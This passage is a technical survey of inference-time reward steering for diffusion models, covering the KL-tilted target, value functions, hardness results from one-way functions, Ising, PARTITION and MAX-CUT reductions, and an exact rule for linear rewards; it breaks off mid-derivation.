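# Steering diffusion models toward higher reward: when the target can be sampled efficiently, and how the choice of closeness penalty matters

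## What it means to steer a diffusion model toward a reward

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, which researchers now also use to generate audio, protein structures and small molecules. A trained diffusion model draws its outputs from a fixed probability distribution, the base distribution p.

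Users often want a more specific output than a typical sample from p. For example, a protein designer wants a molecule that looks natural and also binds to a particular target, and someone restoring a photograph wants a plausible picture that matches the undamaged part. A reward function r represents such a preference by assigning each output x a number r(x), which is higher for preferred outputs. Steering means changing the sampling procedure to make high-reward outputs more likely, without changing the model's weights. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training.

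*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, a tutorial by Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), distinguishes rewards that come from classifiers ("is this protein an enzyme?"), known measurement models ("does this picture match the visible pixels?") and predictors of qualities such as binding strength. The simplest steering method it describes is best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N works with any reward, but N has to be very large when good outputs are rare.

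Steering usually aims for both a high reward and closeness to p, because the output that maximizes the reward alone may be one the model is unlikely to produce.

### Noise, scores and sampling without a reward

Let X be a random output of the base distribution, written as a list of d numbers (pixel values, say), and let Z be a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The noised output at level σ, between 0 and 1, is

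X_σ = √(1−σ²) X + σZ.

At σ = 0 this is the clean output and at σ = 1 it is pure noise. Write p_σ for the distribution of X_σ. The score at level σ is the gradient of its log density,

s_σ(x) = ∇ log p_σ(x),

a vector that points from x in the direction where the noised density rises fastest.

A network can learn this vector without ever seeing a formula for p, thanks to an identity named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie:

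s_σ(x) = ( √(1−σ²) · E[X | X_σ = x] − x ) / σ².

The only unknown on the right is the average clean output given the noisy one. Training adds noise to real data and fits the network to recover the original, with squared error as the penalty. The best possible guess under squared error is exactly that average, so learning to denoise is equivalent to learning the score.

To see what the score contains in one dimension, suppose p produces −1 and +1 with probability one half each. Given a noisy value x, the average clean value is tanh(√(1−σ²) x/σ²). Near σ = 1, this average is close to 0 for moderate x, since the noisy value carries little information about the clean one. For small σ, it rises sharply from about −1 to about +1 as x crosses zero.

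To generate, one runs the noising backwards. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, treated noising as a continuous random process and built on an older theorem about reversing such processes. One version of the forward process is dX = −X dt + √2 dB, where B is Brownian motion and time t corresponds to the noise level with √(1−σ²) = e^(−t). The reverse process is

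dY = (Y + 2 s_σ(Y)) dt + √2 dB,

with σ now falling from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The scores are the only ingredient that depends on the data. In practice the sampler starts from pure noise and takes many short steps, each one a move along the bracketed direction plus a little fresh noise.

The number of steps this needs depends on three errors that build up along the way: the sampler starts from pure noise instead of from the true distribution at the end of the noising process, its steps have finite length, and the learned scores are slightly off. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) bounds all three, and requires only that the average squared error in the scores be small. Earlier bounds either grew exponentially with the dimension, assumed data without well-separated clusters, or required the score estimate to be accurate everywhere, including regions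 that training data never reach.

One version of the theorem assumes nothing about p except that all its outputs lie within some distance R of the origin, which holds for any image with bounded pixel values. Its error measure is the Wasserstein-2 distance. To define this distance between distributions P and Q, pair up random draws X from P and Y from Q in any way that leaves each with its own distribution, and pick the pairing with the smallest average squared gap:

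W₂(P,Q)² = min over pairings of E‖X − Y‖².

If W₂ is small, moving points a short distance on average turns one distribution into the other. Chen and colleagues show that a diffusion sampler reaches W₂ error ε in roughly d³R⁸·max(R, √d)⁴/ε¹² steps, up to logarithmic factors, if it stops slightly before σ = 0 and projects its output back into a ball of radius about R.

Their choice of distance matters because real images probably occupy a thin, lower-dimensional surface inside the space of all pixel arrays, and a sampler that adds Gaussian noise at every step lands just off that surface. Total variation distance, the largest disagreement between two distributions about the probability of any event, is then at its maximum of 1 however good the images look. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) gives a minimal example in which one distribution always outputs 0 and another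 always outputs 0.01. The total variation distance between them is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01.

The powers in the 2022 step count are far too large to describe practice, but later work has cut them drastically. *High-accuracy sampling for diffusion models and log-concave distributions* (Fan Chen et al., 2026) gives a method whose number of score queries grows linearly with the intrinsic dimension of the data and only with the cube of log(1/error), though under a weaker error measure than W₂. The 2022 result is already enough to show that the whole difficulty of generation lies in learning the scores. Once they are learned, sampling is efficient even when p has many separated clusters, a case in which sampling from a given density formula is usually intractable.

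Theorists model this starting point as a score oracle, which lets an algorithm query the exact value of s_σ(x) at any x and any noise level. Real models supply only approximations. The theorems above account for the resulting error when sampling without a reward, but *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) describes its effect on steering as largely an open question. Assuming exact scores limits proofs that a steering algorithm works, but not hardness proofs, since a task that no fast algorithm can solve with exact scores is no easier with approximate ones.

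### The alignment objective and its solution

The two-part goal becomes a single optimization over distributions q:

maximize E_q[r] − λ D(q, p).

The first term is the average reward of outputs drawn from q. D measures how far q is from p, and the positive number λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The best q stays close to p when λ is large and shifts toward higher reward as λ shrinks. The distribution that maximizes the objective is the target, and steering means drawing samples from it.

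Nothing in the goal itself settles what D should be. The standard choice is the KL divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log( q(x)/p(x) ) ],

which compares how much probability the two distributions give to the same outputs. It is infinite as soon as q gives positive probability to something that p never produces.

With this choice the target has a formula, and the derivation takes three lines. Let N = E_p[exp(r(x)/λ)], and let π be the distribution p(x)·exp(r(x)/λ)/N. Then:

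1. KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖p) − E_q[r]/λ + log N, directly from the definition of π.
2. Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives E_q[r] − λ KL(q‖p) = λ log N − λ KL(q‖π).
3. The term λ log N does not depend on q, and KL(q‖π) is never negative and equals zero only for q = π, so q = π is the unique maximizer.

The target, called the tilted distribution, is therefore p reweighted by exp(r/λ). N is its normalizing constant, which makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-point example, if −1 has reward 0 and +1 has reward 1, the tilted distribution produces +1 about 73% of the time with λ = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with λ = 0.1. It produces only −1 or +1, whatever the value of λ.

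The squared Wasserstein distance can also serve as the penalty D, in addition to W₂'s use in evaluating samplers. A change that is small under KL can be large under this penalty, and vice versa. Raising the probability of the value +1 from 50% to 73% gives a KL divergence of about 0.11. The squared Wasserstein distance is about 0.92, because almost a quarter of the probability has to move a distance of 2. Shifting both points to the right by 0.01 gives a squared Wasserstein distance of only 0.0001 but an infinite KL divergence. Under the Wasserstein penalty, the target comes from moving each base sample to a nearby point with a higher reward, so the proofs and algorithms are quite different from those for KL. The rest of this section concerns KL.

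Many tasks that do not mention rewards fit the KL form. Suppose a device measures an unknown image x and returns y = Mx + noise, where M is a known matrix and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_y (unrelated to the σ of the diffusion process). For a picture with a missing patch, M simply keeps the visible pixels. Someone who knows y and believes that x came from p should, by Bayes' rule, hold the belief

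p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · exp( −‖Mx − y‖²/(2σ_y²) ).

This is the tilted distribution with λ = 1 and reward r(x) = −‖Mx − y‖²/(2σ_y²). Sampling from it is called posterior sampling. Choosing another λ is equivalent to assuming that the device's noise variance is λσ_y², so a smaller λ gives the measurement more weight. The reward is a quadratic function of x that curves downward, and this shape greatly affects the running time. Generating an image of a given class is also sampling from a tilted distribution, with λ = 1 and the log of a classifier's probability for that class as the reward.

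### Why a formula for the target is not yet a sampler

The obvious way to apply the formula is to draw many outputs from p, weight each by exp(r/λ), and pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight. This becomes exact as the number of draws grows. But Lu points out that when the base model rarely produces high-reward outputs, nearly all the weight lands on a few draws.

For example, suppose one output in a billion has weight 10¹² and every other output has weight 1. The rare output then contributes 1,000 to the normalizing constant and all the others together contribute about 1, so the target puts 99.9% of its probability on the rare output. A million draws from p will miss that output 999 times in 1,000, and you couldn't tell from the batch that anything was missing.

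A diffusion sampler might do better, since it builds an output gradually and could lean toward good regions from the start. All it needs is the scores of the noised target. Add noise to π exactly as before and call the result π_σ. Its density at x is an average over clean outputs x₀, each weighted by p(x₀)·exp(r(x₀)/λ)/N and by the Gaussian probability that x₀ turns into x. Without the reward factor and N, that average would be p_σ(x). With them, Bayes' rule gives

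π_σ(x) = p_σ(x) · E[ exp(r(X)/λ) | X_σ = x ] / N.

Taking logarithms and then gradients removes N, which is a constant:

∇ log π_σ(x) = s_σ(x) + ∇ log E[ exp(r(X)/λ) | X_σ = x ].

The first term is the base score, which the model supplies. The second is the exact steering correction. The function inside its gradient, log E[exp(r(X)/λ) | X_σ = x], is the value function. It measures how high the finished output's reward is likely to be, given the current noisy output x. Because it averages the exponential of the reward, a small chance of a very high reward can outweigh all the other possible outcomes.

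If we had the value function's gradient, steering would be solved, because the tilted distribution lies in the same bounded region as p and the 2022 guarantee of Chen and colleagues would apply to it with the same R. The ideal steered sampler described by Uehara and colleagues takes each denoising step of the base model and multiplies the probability of every possible next state by exp(value of next state)/exp(value of current state). Over a whole run, the intermediate factors cancel, leaving exp(r(x₀)/λ) from the finished output divided by N from the initial pure noise. This ratio is exactly the reweighting that defines π.

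But the value function generally can't be computed from the score. The score at x gives the average of the clean outputs that x might become, while the value function depends on the average of exp(r/λ) over those outputs. In the two-point example, the average clean output at the noisy state x = 0 is 0, which the model never produces, and the reward at 0 may be unrelated to the rewards at −1 and +1.

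In high dimensions, the value function can be much harder to compute than the score. Suppose that under p each of d coordinates is −1 or +1, chosen by an independent fair coin flip. Every score is then easy to compute, because the tanh formula applies to each coordinate separately. The value function, however, is an average over 2^d sign patterns, or about 10³⁰ when d = 100. This average simplifies for some rewards, but when the reward depends on how the coordinates combine, there may be no efficient way to compute it.

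One can also estimate the value function by simulation, finishing the generation many times from the same noisy state and averaging the results. This works well near the end, when a nearly clean image can only become a few similar images. Near the beginning, the noisy state carries almost no information about the final output, so the average being estimated is nearly N, and the simulation runs into the one-in-a-billion problem again. This matters because the early steps largely determine which cluster of outputs the sampler ends up in.

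In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues considered multiplying a diffusion model's distribution by a second function. They called the operation "straightforward", since one could treat the function as a small perturbation of each denoising step. However, an exact sampler needs the specific perturbation given by the value function. Lu also rewrites the correction as a differential equation, but solving it is no easier than computing the average, and Lu calls the result "a reformulation, not a recipe". Practical methods replace the value function with an estimate, as in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026), and differ mainly in which estimate they use.

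### What counts as efficient, and what counts as hard

An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the dimension d and of the other parameters of the problem, such as R and 1/ε. At d = 100, d³ is a million, while 2^d is about 10³⁰. Whether an efficient algorithm is practical also depends on which parameters the theorem counts. An algorithm whose time is polynomial in the size of the reward may be too slow to be useful for a measurement with very little noise, because the reward is divided by σ_y² and can become very large.

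Steering algorithms only have to sample approximately, usually from a distribution within W₂ distance ε of the target. This requirement is lenient because it allows small displacements of every output as well as large displacements of a few, so proofs of impossibility under it are stronger.

Such proofs rely on an assumption from complexity theory, that NP ⊄ BPP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one seems to require a long search. Many scheduling and packing puzzles belong to it. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can answer in polynomial time with a small probability of error. If NP ⊆ BPP, every problem in NP would have a fast randomized algorithm. Hardly any complexity theorist believes this, though nobody has disproved it. A steering task counts as hard here if an efficient algorithm for it would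 imply NP ⊆ BPP.

To prove that steering is hard, one encodes a hard computational problem as a steering task, with a base distribution whose scores are easy to compute and a reward that concentrates the tilted distribution on the problem's solutions. An efficient sampler would then solve the problem efficiently. This worst-case result rules out a single efficient algorithm that works for every base distribution and every reward of the given type, but a particular image model with a particular reward may still be easy to steer.

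## Hardness proofs: rewards for which no fast sampler can exist under the KL penalty

The rewards in this section are quadratic, with the form r(x) = xᵀAx + b·x for a d × d matrix A and a vector b. Posterior sampling uses such a reward, with A = −MᵀM/(2σ_y²), so the reward curves downward (is concave) in every direction that the device measures. The rank of A is the number of independent directions in which the reward curves. Setting λ = 1 throughout loses no generality, because any other λ only divides A and b by a constant.

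### A one-way function hidden in fine detail

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that no fast general posterior sampler exists if one-way functions exist. Such a sampler still looked possible in early 2024, for reasons the paper reviews. Diffusion models sample quickly without a reward, even from approximate scores. At noise level zero, the steering correction is the gradient of the reward, so the only difficulty was how to handle higher noise.

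A one-way function f is quick to compute but hard to invert. Given f(s) for a random bit string s, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. Most of cryptography relies on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist. If they do, then NP ⊄ BPP, because a proposed inverse is quick to check, so a fast randomized algorithm for NP problems would invert every f. Nobody knows whether the converse holds. Assuming that one-way functions exist gives hardness for typical inputs, not only for rare, specially chosen ones.

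The natural first attempt is a base distribution that outputs (s, f(s)) for a random s, with every bit written as −1 or +1. Sampling from it only requires choosing s and computing f(s). A posterior sampler given the second half as its measurement must produce a matching first half, which means inverting f.

The problem with this attempt is that the scores may be hard to compute. At intermediate noise levels, a noisy point is close to a huge number of valid pairs, and computing the score requires averaging over them. The difficult noise levels run from about 1 to √d; they can exceed 1 because Gupta and colleagues add noise without shrinking the output first. If the scores are intractable, no diffusion model could have learned this distribution, and the example would be irrelevant to steering.

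The published construction avoids this by storing each bit of f(s) in a place where moderate noise erases it. The output has two blocks of coordinates:

- For each bit of s, one coordinate comes from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centred at +R or −R according to the bit, where R = C log d for a large constant C.
- For each bit of f(s), one coordinate comes from a standard Gaussian restricted to a grid with spacing ε = 1/(C√(log d)). If the bit is +1, the grid consists of the multiples of ε. If the bit is −1, the whole grid shifts by ε/2.

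For example, with ε = 0.2, a +1 bit could appear as −0.4, 0.6 or 1.2, and a −1 bit as −0.5, 0.7 or 1.1. The values on both grids follow the same bell curve, so the bit is encoded only in the grid's phase. Finally, dividing the whole output by R brings it to an ordinary scale.

The scores are now easy to compute at every noise level. When the noise is much larger than ε√(log d), it blurs the grids until the two phases are practically indistinguishable. All coordinates are then nearly independent, and the score splits into one-dimensional problems. When the noise is much smaller than R/√(log d), a network can recover s from the signs of the first block. It can then find which grid each remaining coordinate uses from f(s), which is easy to compute. Given s, the coordinates are again independent. The two ranges overlap, so at least one method always applies. A neural network of polynomial size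 can therefore approximate every score without inverting f, which makes sampling without a reward fast.

A posterior sampler, on the other hand, would invert f as follows. Suppose we want an s with f(s) = z.

1. For each bit of z, draw a grid value with the matching phase and add measurement noise. The result has the distribution of a real measurement.
2. Run the posterior sampler on it.
3. Take the signs of the first block of the output.

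The measurement noise is much smaller than the grid spacing, so the measurement determines every bit of z, and nearly all the posterior probability lies on outputs whose first block encodes a valid inverse. Gupta and colleagues show that this procedure succeeds with probability at least 1/4, far more often than any efficient algorithm can invert a one-way function.

Their theorem covers any number of measurements m between d^0.01 and d/2, with noise of about 1/log² d. For every such m, there is a base distribution with easily computable scores for which posterior sampling takes superpolynomial time, meaning more than any fixed power of d. This holds even if the sampler only has to land within 0.1 of a true posterior sample 90% of the time, for 90% of measurements. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, the lower bound on sampling time rises to 2^Ω(m), which means at least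 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0.

*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) gives a simple example of what goes wrong. The base distribution has several well-separated clusters, and only some of them contain outputs that fit the measurement. The scores at high noise can be the same whichever clusters fit. A sampler that starts from noise then ends up in one cluster before the scores contain any information about which cluster was right.

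### Rejection sampling and particle methods

Rejection sampling always works, but it is slow. It draws x from the base model, accepts it with probability exp(−‖Mx − y‖²/(2σ_y²)), and otherwise tries again. The accepted output follows the posterior exactly, apart from the base model's error.

To see how long this takes, consider a single measurement, scaled so that Mx usually falls in an interval of constant length. About 1/σ_y segments of length σ_y cover this interval, so a typical measurement comes from a segment whose probability is at least of order σ_y, and about 1/σ_y draws are enough to hit that segment. With m measurements, small balls replace the segments and the number of draws grows to (constant/σ_y)^m. Ten measurements with noise 0.1 require on the order of 10¹⁰ draws, before counting the constant.

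On the hard distribution, where σ_y is about 1/log² d, rejection sampling takes 2^O(m log log d) draws, while the lower bound is 2^Ω(m). The exponents differ by a factor of order log log d, and ln ln d is only about 2.6 when d is a million. So if exponentially hard one-way functions exist, rejection sampling is close to optimal when nothing is assumed about the base distribution.

Particle methods, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, are a popular attempt to do better. They denoise many samples ("particles") in parallel, estimate at each step how promising each one is, duplicate the good ones and drop the bad ones. For many of these methods, the output provably converges to the correct distribution as the number of particles grows to infinity. But each particle takes polynomial time, so if polynomially many were always enough, the method would be an efficient posterior sampler. Gupta and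 colleagues conclude that polynomially many particles cannot suffice in general, and that under the stronger assumption the number must be exponential in m.

*Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026) gives a bound that looks much better, in which the part of the error due to using finitely many particles falls in proportion to one over the square root of their number. The two results are compatible because this bound requires conditions on the scores and the guidance under which the effect of early errors gradually fades. The bound also contains terms that extra particles don't reduce, including one for the mismatch between the guidance and the true value function.

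We know more about how accurate guidance must be for language models, where generation takes T steps and the target again reweights the model's outputs by a reward. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that any method without guidance at intermediate steps takes time exponential in T in the worst case. With guidance whose Bellman error is at most about 1/T, a particle method needs only polynomial time. The Bellman error measures how far the estimated value of a partial output deviates from the average estimate one step later, and it is zero for the true value function (in exponentiated form). If the same relation holds for diffusion samplers, then no efficient procedure can produce guidance that accurate on the distribution of Gupta and colleagues.

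### Quadratic rewards on the corners of a cube

*Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without cryptography. Its base distribution is uniform on the 2^d corners of the cube {−1, +1}^d, the coin-flip example from the previous section, so every score has an explicit formula. Tilting this distribution by exp(−½xᵀQx), for a symmetric matrix Q, gives an Ising model, which physicists introduced to describe magnets. Each coordinate represents a small magnet pointing up or down, and the entries of Q determine whether the tilt favors agreement or disagreement between each pair.

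An efficient steering algorithm for quadratic rewards would therefore be an efficient sampler for every Ising model, and earlier work had already shown that no such sampler is likely to exist. The difficulty depends only on the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q, because adding a multiple c of the identity matrix to Q changes xᵀQx by cd at every corner, and normalization removes this constant shift. If the gap may exceed 2 by any fixed amount, an efficient sampler for all such Q would imply NP = RP, which is equivalent to NP ⊆ BPP. For gaps between 1 and 2, the evidence of hardness is weaker and concerns algorithms that can be expressed through low-degree polynomials. Below 1, efficient samplers exist, including Glauber dynamics, which repeatedly redraws one coordinate given all the others, and Bruna and Han's tilted transport.

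Reaching this threshold takes very little precision. In posterior sampling, Q is MᵀM/σ_y². If M has norm 1 and doesn't measure every direction, the gap is 1/σ_y², which exceeds 2 when σ_y is below about 0.71. That is a lot of noise for coordinates that are −1 or +1. However, the hard matrices come from regular graphs (networks in which every node has the same number of neighbours), so they involve many measured directions at once.

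Smoothing the sharp corners leaves the problem just as hard, which matters because images do not consist of −1s and +1s. Bruna and Han replace each corner with a narrow Gaussian cloud whose variance is much smaller than 1/√d (for d = 10,000, a standard deviation well below 0.1). Any posterior sampler for this smooth version with total variation error e yields a sampler for the Ising model with error at most 1.1e.

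### A single concave direction

Both of these constructions use many measurements, but Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) show in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* that one is enough. They start from PARTITION, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether d given integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. If w is the vector of integers and x gives each integer a sign according to its group, an equal split exists exactly when some x in {−1, +1}^d satisfies w·x = 0.

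The base distribution is again uniform on the corners of the cube. The reward is

r(x) = −(d+5)(w·x)²,

so A = −(d+5)wwᵀ, a matrix of rank 1. The reward is zero at a solution of PARTITION and negative at every other corner. In the language of measurements, a device has measured the single number w·x and read 0, with noise variance 1/(2(d+5)).

Take w = (3, 1, 1, 1), so d = 4 and the factor is 9. The 16 sign vectors divide up as follows.

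| w·x | Sign vectors | Weight of each, exp(−9(w·x)²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| ±2 | 6 | e^−36, about 2 × 10^−16 |
| ±4 | 6 | e^−144 |
| ±6 | 2 | e^−324 |

The two solutions are (1, −1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1), which put the 3 in one group and the three 1s in the other. Their combined probability is 1/8 under the base distribution. After tilting, all other outcomes together have a probability of about 7 × 10^−16, so a single sample from the target almost certainly solves the problem.

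In general, every solution has weight 1. At any other corner, w·x is a nonzero integer, so its square is at least 1 and the corner's weight is at most e^−(d+5). There are at most 2^d such corners, so their total weight is at most 2^d·e^−(d+5), which is less than e^−5 and therefore below 1/100. Flipping every sign of a solution gives another solution, so if there is one, there are at least two, and together the solutions have probability at least 2/(2 + 1/100) = 200/201.

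Moitra and colleagues allow the sampler a Wasserstein error W₂ of 1/4. They round its output to the nearest corner by taking signs. If the signs differ from those of the true sample, the output is at least a distance of 1 away from it, so with a squared error of 1/16, the signs differ with probability at most 1/16. The rounded output is therefore a solution with probability more than 90%, and adding up the numbers shows whether it is one. When no solution exists, this check always fails. An efficient sampler would thus give a fast randomized algorithm for PARTITION, which would imply NP ⊆ BPP.

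Bruna and Han cite a theorem that, in a fairly general setting, plain reweighting (importance sampling) needs about exp(KL(π‖p)) draws, where π is the target. In the same example, with w = (3, 1, 1, 1), the KL divergence is almost exactly log 8, so about eight draws are enough. If the pattern is extended to w = (d−1, 1, …, 1), there are still only two solutions, but 2^d corners, so the number of draws grows to about 2^(d−1), or roughly 6 × 10²⁹ for d = 100.

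### Why the size of the numbers matters

Reweighting is hopeless for the vector (99, 1, …, 1), but the same vector is a trivial instance of PARTITION. More generally, dynamic programming solves PARTITION easily when the integers are small. It goes through the integers in order and keeps a list of the signed sums reachable so far. For (3, 1, 1, 1), the list starts as ±3, becomes ±2 and ±4, then ±1, ±3 and ±5, and ends as 0, ±2, ±4 and ±6. If the integers sum to S, the list never has more than 2S + 1 entries, however many sign vectors there are.

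The same procedure can sample from the tilted distribution if it also records how many sign vectors lead to each sum. It then chooses a final sum with probability proportional to its count times exp(−(d+5)·sum²) and traces a random path back through the lists. Steering toward the PARTITION reward is therefore easy on the cube when the integers are of moderate size. It becomes hard only when the number of digits grows with d, so that the integers can be as large as 2^d.

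The theorem excludes algorithms whose running time is polynomial in d and in the radius of the base distribution, but not algorithms whose running time may also grow polynomially with ‖A‖, the size of the matrix. Moitra and colleagues note this limit and think an algorithm of the second kind is unlikely to exist for rank-1 concave rewards, but the question is open.

When the entries of the interaction matrix are moderate, a hardness proof would need a base distribution with more complicated structure than the uniform distribution on the cube. *Sampling Approximately Low-Rank Ising Models* (2022) gives a polynomial-time sampler for Ising models whose interaction matrix has all but a constant number of its eigenvalues in a short interval. Rank-1 matrices satisfy this condition because all but one of their eigenvalues are zero. The PARTITION reduction uses rank-1 models, so the sampler's running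 time must depend on the size of the entries unless NP ⊆ BPP.

The cryptographic construction of Gupta and colleagues needs many measurements, at least d^0.01 and in the stronger version as many as the exponent of the running time, but the noise is a moderate 1/log² d. The PARTITION construction of Moitra and colleagues needs only one measurement, but it has to be almost free of noise. Rescaling w to length 1 makes the two noise levels comparable, and it divides the noise by the length of w. With 100 integers of size about 2^100, the rescaled noise is below 10^−30, and no instrument is nearly that precise.

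At realistic noise levels, a single measurement usually leaves the target efficient to sample. The rejection-sampling bound of Gupta and colleagues applies with m = 1 and gives a running time polynomial in d and 1/σ_y for all but a small fraction of measurements. The exceptions are readings that the base distribution would almost never produce. For w = (99, 1, …, 1), w·x is nearly always within a few dozen of +99 or −99, so a reading of 0 is extremely unlikely. When someone restores a real photograph with an accurate model, the reading comes from that photograph and is likely to be typical. But a user who designs a reward may well ask for something that the model almost never generates.

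### Convex rewards in many directions

The second reduction by Moitra and colleagues concerns convex rewards and does not rely on large numbers. It starts from MAX-CUT, the problem of labeling each of a graph's d vertices 0 or 1 so that as many edges as possible join a 0 to a 1. Deciding whether some labeling gives at least k such edges is NP-hard.

The base distribution is uniform on {0, 1}^d, and the reward is

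r(x) = (d+100) · Σ (x_u − x_v)²,

where the sum runs over all edges (u, v). Each term is 1 if the edge joins different labels and 0 otherwise, so the reward equals d + 100 times the number of cut edges. As a sum of squares it is convex. Any labelling short of the maximum cuts at least one edge fewer, and its weight is smaller than that of the best labelling by a factor of at least e^(d+100). Since there are at most 2^d labellings, the best ones together have a probability of more than 99%.

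For a square with four vertices and four edges, 2 of the 16 labellings cut every edge, 12 cut two edges and 2 cut none. Here d + 100 = 104, so each labelling that cuts two edges has weight e^−208 relative to one that cuts all four.

PARTITION is hard only because two sums can differ by a tiny amount relative to the integers involved. But the number of cut edges is a whole number no larger than d²/2, and a difference of 1 is substantial on that scale. The entries of the matrix A therefore have magnitude at most about d² + 100d, and the theorem holds even for algorithms whose running time may grow polynomially with ‖A‖. However, A can have rank as high as d − 1.

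When a quadratic reward has high rank, it makes little difference to hardness whether the reward curves up or down. If the labels are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, with the reward divided by 4 to compensate, every corner has the same squared length d. Subtracting c‖x‖² then lowers the reward by the same amount at every corner, so the tilted distribution stays the same, but for large enough c the reward is concave. Concave quadratics of high rank are therefore also hard with entries of moderate size, which agrees with the results on Ising models.

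This trick fails for rewards that curve in only a few directions, because c‖x‖² curves in all d directions. For low-rank rewards, it matters whether the curvature is convex or concave. Moitra and colleagues have an efficient algorithm for convex quadratics of constant rank, while their PARTITION result needs only a single concave direction. In their later paper on the tractability landscape, they therefore describe convexity and low dimension as "provably necessary" for their algorithm's guarantee under KL. (Under the Wasserstein penalty, concave quadratics become tractable and convex ones can be hard.) Given the caveat about large entries, the case for requiring convexity is weaker than the case for requiring low dimension.

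### How contrived the hard cases are

Gupta and colleagues build their hard distribution from the outputs of a one-way function, which image models are not trained on in practice. They call the distribution "not very 'nice'" and note that people routinely run approximate posterior samplers with decent results. They take their theorem to mean that any positive theory has to assume something about the data.

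*Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, examines the source of the hardness. It returns to the simple pairs (s, f(s)), now with a small Gaussian cloud around each pair. Given a noisy reading of the second half, a posterior sample reveals the inverse of f, which can take exponential time to find. If one also has a rough estimate of x that is off by less than 1/3, the estimate singles out one pair, and only a single Gaussian is left to sample from. All of the difficulty in this example is therefore in finding the right region.

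Having many measurements does not by itself make a problem hard, either. *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (2026) studies signals in which only about s coordinates are nonzero, observed through a random measurement matrix. It gives a polynomial-time posterior sampler when the number of measurements is s up to logarithmic factors, which is near the minimum. The hard constructions measure the coordinates in which the information is hardest to use, whereas a random matrix mixes all the coordinates.

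There is also evidence of hardness for rewards that were not specially designed. Bruna and Han describe results on the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, an Ising model in which Q is a random Gaussian matrix. When the eigenvalue gap exceeds 4, every sampler whose output distribution changes smoothly with Q fails. This is weaker than an NP-hardness result because it does not rule out less stable samplers, but it applies to typical matrices rather than the worst ones.

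### The cost of sampling without a reward

Sampling from the base distribution also requires a minimum amount of computation, though far less. Xun and Price (2026), in *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling*, assume score estimates whose average error is polynomially small. They show that in the worst case every sampler in d dimensions must evaluate the score network about √d times, up to logarithmic factors, even if its output is allowed a total variation error of 0.99. The best general upper bound under the same assumptions is about d. For a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, d is 196,608 and √d is about 443.

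In the proof, the sampler doesn't know the scale at which the data have structure. Let p consist of n narrow clusters at randomly chosen corners of the cube, with n unknown to the sampler. A score query at noise level τ returns, in effect, an average over the clusters at a distance of about τ√d from the query point. If there are very many clusters at that distance, the average is almost the same as if every corner had one, and the answer reveals nothing about which corners have clusters. If there are no clusters at that distance, the query point is so improbable that an error there hardly affects the average accuracy, and an adversary can return the same uninformative answer.

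A query is informative only when n falls in a window between these extremes. The window spans a factor of about e^√d, whereas n can range over a factor of e^(cd) for some constant c. A sampler therefore has to try about √d noise levels to find an informative one. Xun and Price see this as a formal reason why diffusion models use a schedule of noise levels.

In practice, many samplers produce good images in a few steps. Real data may have more structure than the worst case, and the theorem doesn't cover distilled models (networks trained to imitate many denoising steps at once), because their training can store extra information about p. The proof also relies on errors in the scores, and it is an open question whether √d queries are still necessary with exact scores.

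The two kinds of lower bound measure different resources. Xun and Price count queries and place no limit on computation between them, since the difficulty in their setting is finding where p's probability lies. In the PARTITION and MAX-CUT reductions, the algorithm is given p in full before it makes any queries, and the exact scores have a simple formula. The computation time goes into finding which of the 2^d corners have the highest reward, so a faster or more accurate score network would not help.

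## Linear rewards: an exact steering rule with a proof

A linear reward has the form r(x) = b·x for a fixed vector b, which is the previous section's quadratic reward with A = 0. For linear rewards, steering under the KL penalty is efficient for every base distribution with bounded outputs, however many clusters it has. Moitra and colleagues proved this in February 2026, in the same paper as the PARTITION result. They at first thought nobody had noticed it before, but in their later paper on the tractability landscape they note that it is implicit in GLASS Flows, a sampling method from 2025.

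### Completing the square

The target is proportional to p(x)·exp(v·x) with v = b/λ, so a smaller λ means a longer v. Write a = √(1−σ²). After adding noise of level σ, the target's density at x is proportional to

∫ p(x₀) · exp( v·x₀ − ‖x − a x₀‖²/(2σ²) ) dx₀.

The first term in the exponent comes from the reward and the second from the Gaussian noise. Adding a linear function to a quadratic only moves the quadratic's centre, so the two terms merge. With the shifted point x′ = x + σ²v/a, expanding the squares gives

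v·x₀ − ‖x − a x₀‖²/(2σ²) = −‖x′ − a x₀‖²/(2σ²) + v·x/a + σ²‖v‖²/(2a²).

The last two terms don't involve x₀ and come out of the integral. What stays inside is the noised base density at x′, so π_σ(x) equals a constant times exp(v·x/a)·p_σ(x′). Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the identity

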